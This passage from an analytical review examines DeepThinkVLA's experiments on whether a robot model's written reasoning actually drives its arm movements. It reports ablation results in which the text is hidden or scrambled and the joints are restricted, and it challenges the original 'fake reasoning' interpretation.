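### Hiding and scrambling the text

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, tested when written reasoning affects a robot arm's movements. Their model writes a short description and the next step, then generates a set of movements. After training on demonstrations alone, the model succeeded in 96.8% of LIBERO tasks with its own text, 96.4% when they replaced the text with placeholders and 85.1% when they replaced it with random words.

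The text was therefore almost unnecessary for these tasks, although bad text could still hurt performance. Random words had the largest effect in the Goal suite, where all the tasks share a scene, reducing success from 96.8% to 60.2%. As with injected activations, this shows that the text can change the movements, but not that it normally guides them. Random words are also unusual input that could disrupt the network. Inserting sensible text for another task in the same scene would be a better test, because the arm would do the other task if it followed the text.

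Yin and colleagues then restricted the range of the arm's joints, so that it needed different movements to carry out the same plan. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it mainly for completing tasks:

| Model | Normal joints | Restricted joints | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no written reasoning | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| Demonstrations only, own text | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
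| Demonstrations only, text hidden | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| With reinforcement learning, own text | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| With reinforcement learning, text hidden | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

The model trained only on demonstrations lost about as much as the one that wrote no reasoning. Yin and colleagues therefore call its text "fake reasoning" and conclude that reinforcement learning made the text matter. Their results with the text hidden don't fit this conclusion well. With restricted joints, hiding the text lowered success by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning and 3.8 points after it, so the text mattered about equally before and after. Reinforcement learning also improved success by about 8 points whether or not the text was visible, so most of its benefit didn't depend on the text.

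Yin and colleagues also trained a version that never wrote any reasoning. After the same reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 93.8% of tasks with normal joints, compared with 97.0% for the version that wrote its reasoning. With its text hidden, that version still succeeded in 96.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to write the text, not from reading it while the arm moved. In Dretske's terms, the written reasoning was mainly a structuring cause of the arm's success on these tasks, and only rarely a triggering cause.
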